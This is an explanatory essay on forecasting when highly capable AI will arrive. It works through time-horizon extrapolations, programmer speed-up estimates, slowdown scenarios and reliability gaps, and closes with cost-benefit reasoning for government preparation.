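Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition, a model and most of their data, but their medians are still two years apart. Forecasts also move both earlier and later over time. Metaculus's median for human-level AI was 2052 in early 2022, and its forecasts are now far earlier. Lifland moved his median for AI that matches top experts from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after he and his colleagues corrected errors in their model, then moved it earlier in 2026.

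A business may care less about when AI can do a job than about when most of its competitors will use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Because AI has spread faster so far, he suggests ten years as a starting estimate. With a ten-year delay, AI that could do most office work in 2030 would not be doing it in most offices until around 2040.

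### From a trend to a date

METR's time horizons can be turned into a date with three numbers: a starting value, a doubling time and a target. Suppose the target is a working year, or 2,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so it would take

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings

to get there. Starting from the 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours that METR published for Claude Mythos Preview in May takes 9.3 doublings.

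| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | August 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | June 2029 |
| 131 days | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| 196.5 days | January 2030 | May 2031 |

Changing the doubling time moves the forecast dates by more than two years, and changing the success rate moves them by about one. Other choices matter less. In April Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he requires for automated programming from three working years to one, at 80% success. This saves only 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the dates in the four-month row for 50% success would be five months later.

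Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did a similar calculation with a target of a one-month horizon at 80% success. If the horizon doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, it would reach that target after four years, in the summer of 2029. The post expressed limited confidence in extrapolating for four years, because growth in compute would probably slow towards the end, while growth in the horizon might speed up. The same calculation from the Mythos result gives January 2029.

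A more direct method asks how much AI speeds up programmers. AI Futures Project assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubled programmers' speed in the summer of 2026, that the excess doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to full automation. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

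and gives a date of about May 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure. In a METR study, programmers worked 4% to 20% faster with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 4% moves the date to the spring of 2030. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which would move it to September 2027. They had reported a 25% speed-up seven months earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because the fourfold figure is the median answer of 30 heavy users of the company's programming tool, while the 25% figure is an average from a survey of employees.

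### Allowing for a slowdown

All these calculations assume that the trend continues. The following example tests how much this matters, using the 80% time horizon and probabilities invented for illustration. If there is no slowdown, there is a 25% chance that the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 50% chance that it doubles every four months and a 25% chance that it doubles every 196.5 days. If there is a slowdown, the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and every two years after that, so it reaches 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2036.

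| Chance of a slowdown | 2,000 hours by the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% | June 2029 |
| 30% | 18% | 53% | 70% | June 2029 |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% | Autumn 2036 |

The first 30 points don't change the median, but the next 30 move it by seven years. Real forecasts have more than four possible outcomes, so their medians change less abruptly. But two people who agree about the current trend can still have medians several years apart just because one thinks a slowdown is slightly more likely than not, so the chance by a given year is more informative than the median.

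Alexander suggested a simpler rule in the comments on his Astral Codex Ten review. If progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, he put the chance of human-level AI in the next five to ten years at about two thirds. One reader objected that the whole approach might be wrong, or that investors might abandon the industry, which could add decades. Alexander replied that a crash would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres and carry on. Another reader pointed out that nobody would build new chip factories after a crash, so the supply of computing power would stop accelerating.

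The table also doesn't cover whether AI with a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks could do most intellectual work. If there is a 50% chance that it could, the 53% probability for the end of 2030 drops to about 26%, which is well short of certainty but far too high to ignore.

### Should past mistakes make forecasts earlier?

Forecasters have underestimated AI several times in a row. Subtracting a few years from their current estimates is reasonable if they still use the method that misled them. But a forecaster may have already shortened the doubling time from 196.5 days to four months, which moves the date in the table for 80% success from May 2031 to June 2029. Subtracting another two years because earlier forecasts were too slow would then count the same evidence twice.

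Corrections in the other direction, toward later dates, have sometimes worked. In 2025 Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the date for an AI that programs better than the best people. He used 2030 instead, to allow for mistakes he had not found, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Halstead made a similar change to the newer model's results, which gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035.

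Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. Agreement between methods has been misleading before. In 2022, four of Cotra's six anchors produced dates within 20 years of 2050, the Metaculus forecast was 2052, and AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given 2062. Alexander wondered at the time whether so much agreement was a sign of truth or a reason for suspicion. Metaculus forecasters may simply have read Cotra's report.

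AI Futures Project now reports a similar agreement. Its extrapolations from time horizons, programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue give much the same date, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version of the speed-up model before he chose his inputs for the full one.

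A reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had a similar effect in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if her model had given a date that sounded absurd. Alexander thought this unlikely, since only one study had the kind of figure for algorithmic progress she needed. The reader replied that in her 2022 revision she reached a much earlier date by changing other parts of the model. Outsiders can't settle this, but it is a good reason to ask which inputs a forecaster chose before seeing the answer.

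### Self-driving cars and the last few per cent

The best-known AI forecasts that proved too early were about self-driving cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

Such forecasts can fail even if progress is exponential. Suppose a self-driving car makes a serious mistake on one trip in 100, and the public will accept one in 100,000. The developers must make mistakes 1,000 times rarer, which takes ten halvings. If each halving takes a year, a car that already seems nearly finished is a decade away from general use. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever compared language models to self-driving cars, saying that his Tesla looked as if it could do everything but clearly had a long way to go in reliability.

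The same reasoning applies to time horizons. METR's formula gives the horizon at any success rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes 7.7 doublings, or about two and a half years at four months each. AI would then complete year-long tasks half the time in July 2028, but 99% of the time only in early 2031. The estimate is rough because METR's data provide little information about such high success rates. Driving requires that reliability because a crash can't be undone, but many jobs don't. Programmers, for example, can run their code and fix it.

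Writing on the economics of AI in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but not for tasks it cannot yet do at all. He cites a 2016 list of what AI could do that did not mention answering questions, programming or mathematics, three of its most prominent uses by 2025. A forecaster who had extended the trends on that list would have missed all three.

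For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil starts from the fact that evolution produced the human brain. He takes 10⁴⁵ FLOP as the most computation that could have gone into finding its learning algorithm, and assumes that AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ FLOP in total so far. He gives every factor of ten in between an equal chance of being the one at which they find an algorithm as good. If their total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of success by then is

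3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends heavily on treating each factor of ten alike, and there is little evidence for doing so. It is still notable that someone who expects general AI to take decades can see a chance of at least 10% that it comes by 2030.

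### AI researchers and the supply of chips

If the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 2,000 hours in June 2029, after nine doublings. If AI speeds up AI research so that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves to June 2028. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the date moves to February 2031.

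Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, shows how strong the feedback might be. His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. At the model's initial growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take ten years. With growing investment and AI doing more of the research, the median in his simulation was three years.

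Faster programming speeds up research by less than it may seem. If programming is half of a researcher's work and becomes four times faster, the remaining time is

0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625

of the original, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the pace. This may be why a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which AI Futures Project cites, puts the overall gain for AI researchers at 1.7 times, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in programming. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is better evidence of real acceleration, because it concerns results instead of working speed. The AI Futures Project has meanwhile made its own model somewhat slower at this stage, since developers must train a new model before they can benefit from most improvements.

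Growth in compute could slow in the meantime. *Takeoff speeds update* forecasts that training compute will keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, because of the cost. Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months, with 3.6-fold growth from more computation and threefold from better algorithms. If the largest training runs stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would double every seven and a half months, or more slowly if the lack of compute also held back research.

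There was no sign of a chip shortage in the autumn of 2026. In November Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), had shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. The number of chips rose by only about 65%. The rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, which Broadcom can't repeat every quarter. Chip supply is therefore a weaker reason to expect a slowdown before 2030 than after it. Forecasters who rely on growth continuing into the 2030s need to explain who will pay for it.

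### Preparing for an uncertain date

A government does not need to think that very capable AI will probably arrive by 2030 in order to prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. If p is the chance of short timelines, preparation is worth its cost when

p × (harm it would prevent) > cost

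Suppose a measure would prevent $20 billion of damage if such AI arrives by 2030 and would otherwise be wasted. If it costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, but if it costs $10 billion, the probability has to be above 50%. At the 26% from the earlier illustration, a government should take the measure if it costs $1 billion but not if it costs $10 billion.

The cheap measures include drafting laws in advance, testing models independently and tracking how much AI research is automated. Most would be useful even if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2045. Other measures are expensive or hard to reverse. A student who drops out of medical school because they expect doctors to be obsolete soon may lose a career, and a foundation that spends all its money by 2028 can't fund anything in 2035. Officials who warn of an emergency that doesn't happen will find it harder to get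 attention the next time. Sarma and colleagues recommend waiting for visible effects on jobs before changing labor policy, but responding to security risks as soon as models show dangerous abilities.

Assuming long timelines can also do harm. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety depended partly on Cotra's forecast, and *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* claims that the forecast's late date probably led to worse decisions, but doesn't name any. Alexander warns against treating doubts about a forecast as a reason to relax, because an uncertain forecast can be too late as well as too early.

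Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance the signs that would force a government to reconsider its plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Officials could then postpone the most expensive measures until the trigger, but this helps only if they still have enough time to act. Going from two-week tasks to year-long ones takes 4.6 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes 89 days, 19 months if it takes four months, and 30 months if it takes 196.5 days. An agency that needs two years to write and enforce a rule would have to start before the trigger, unless growth has returned to its slower long-run rate.
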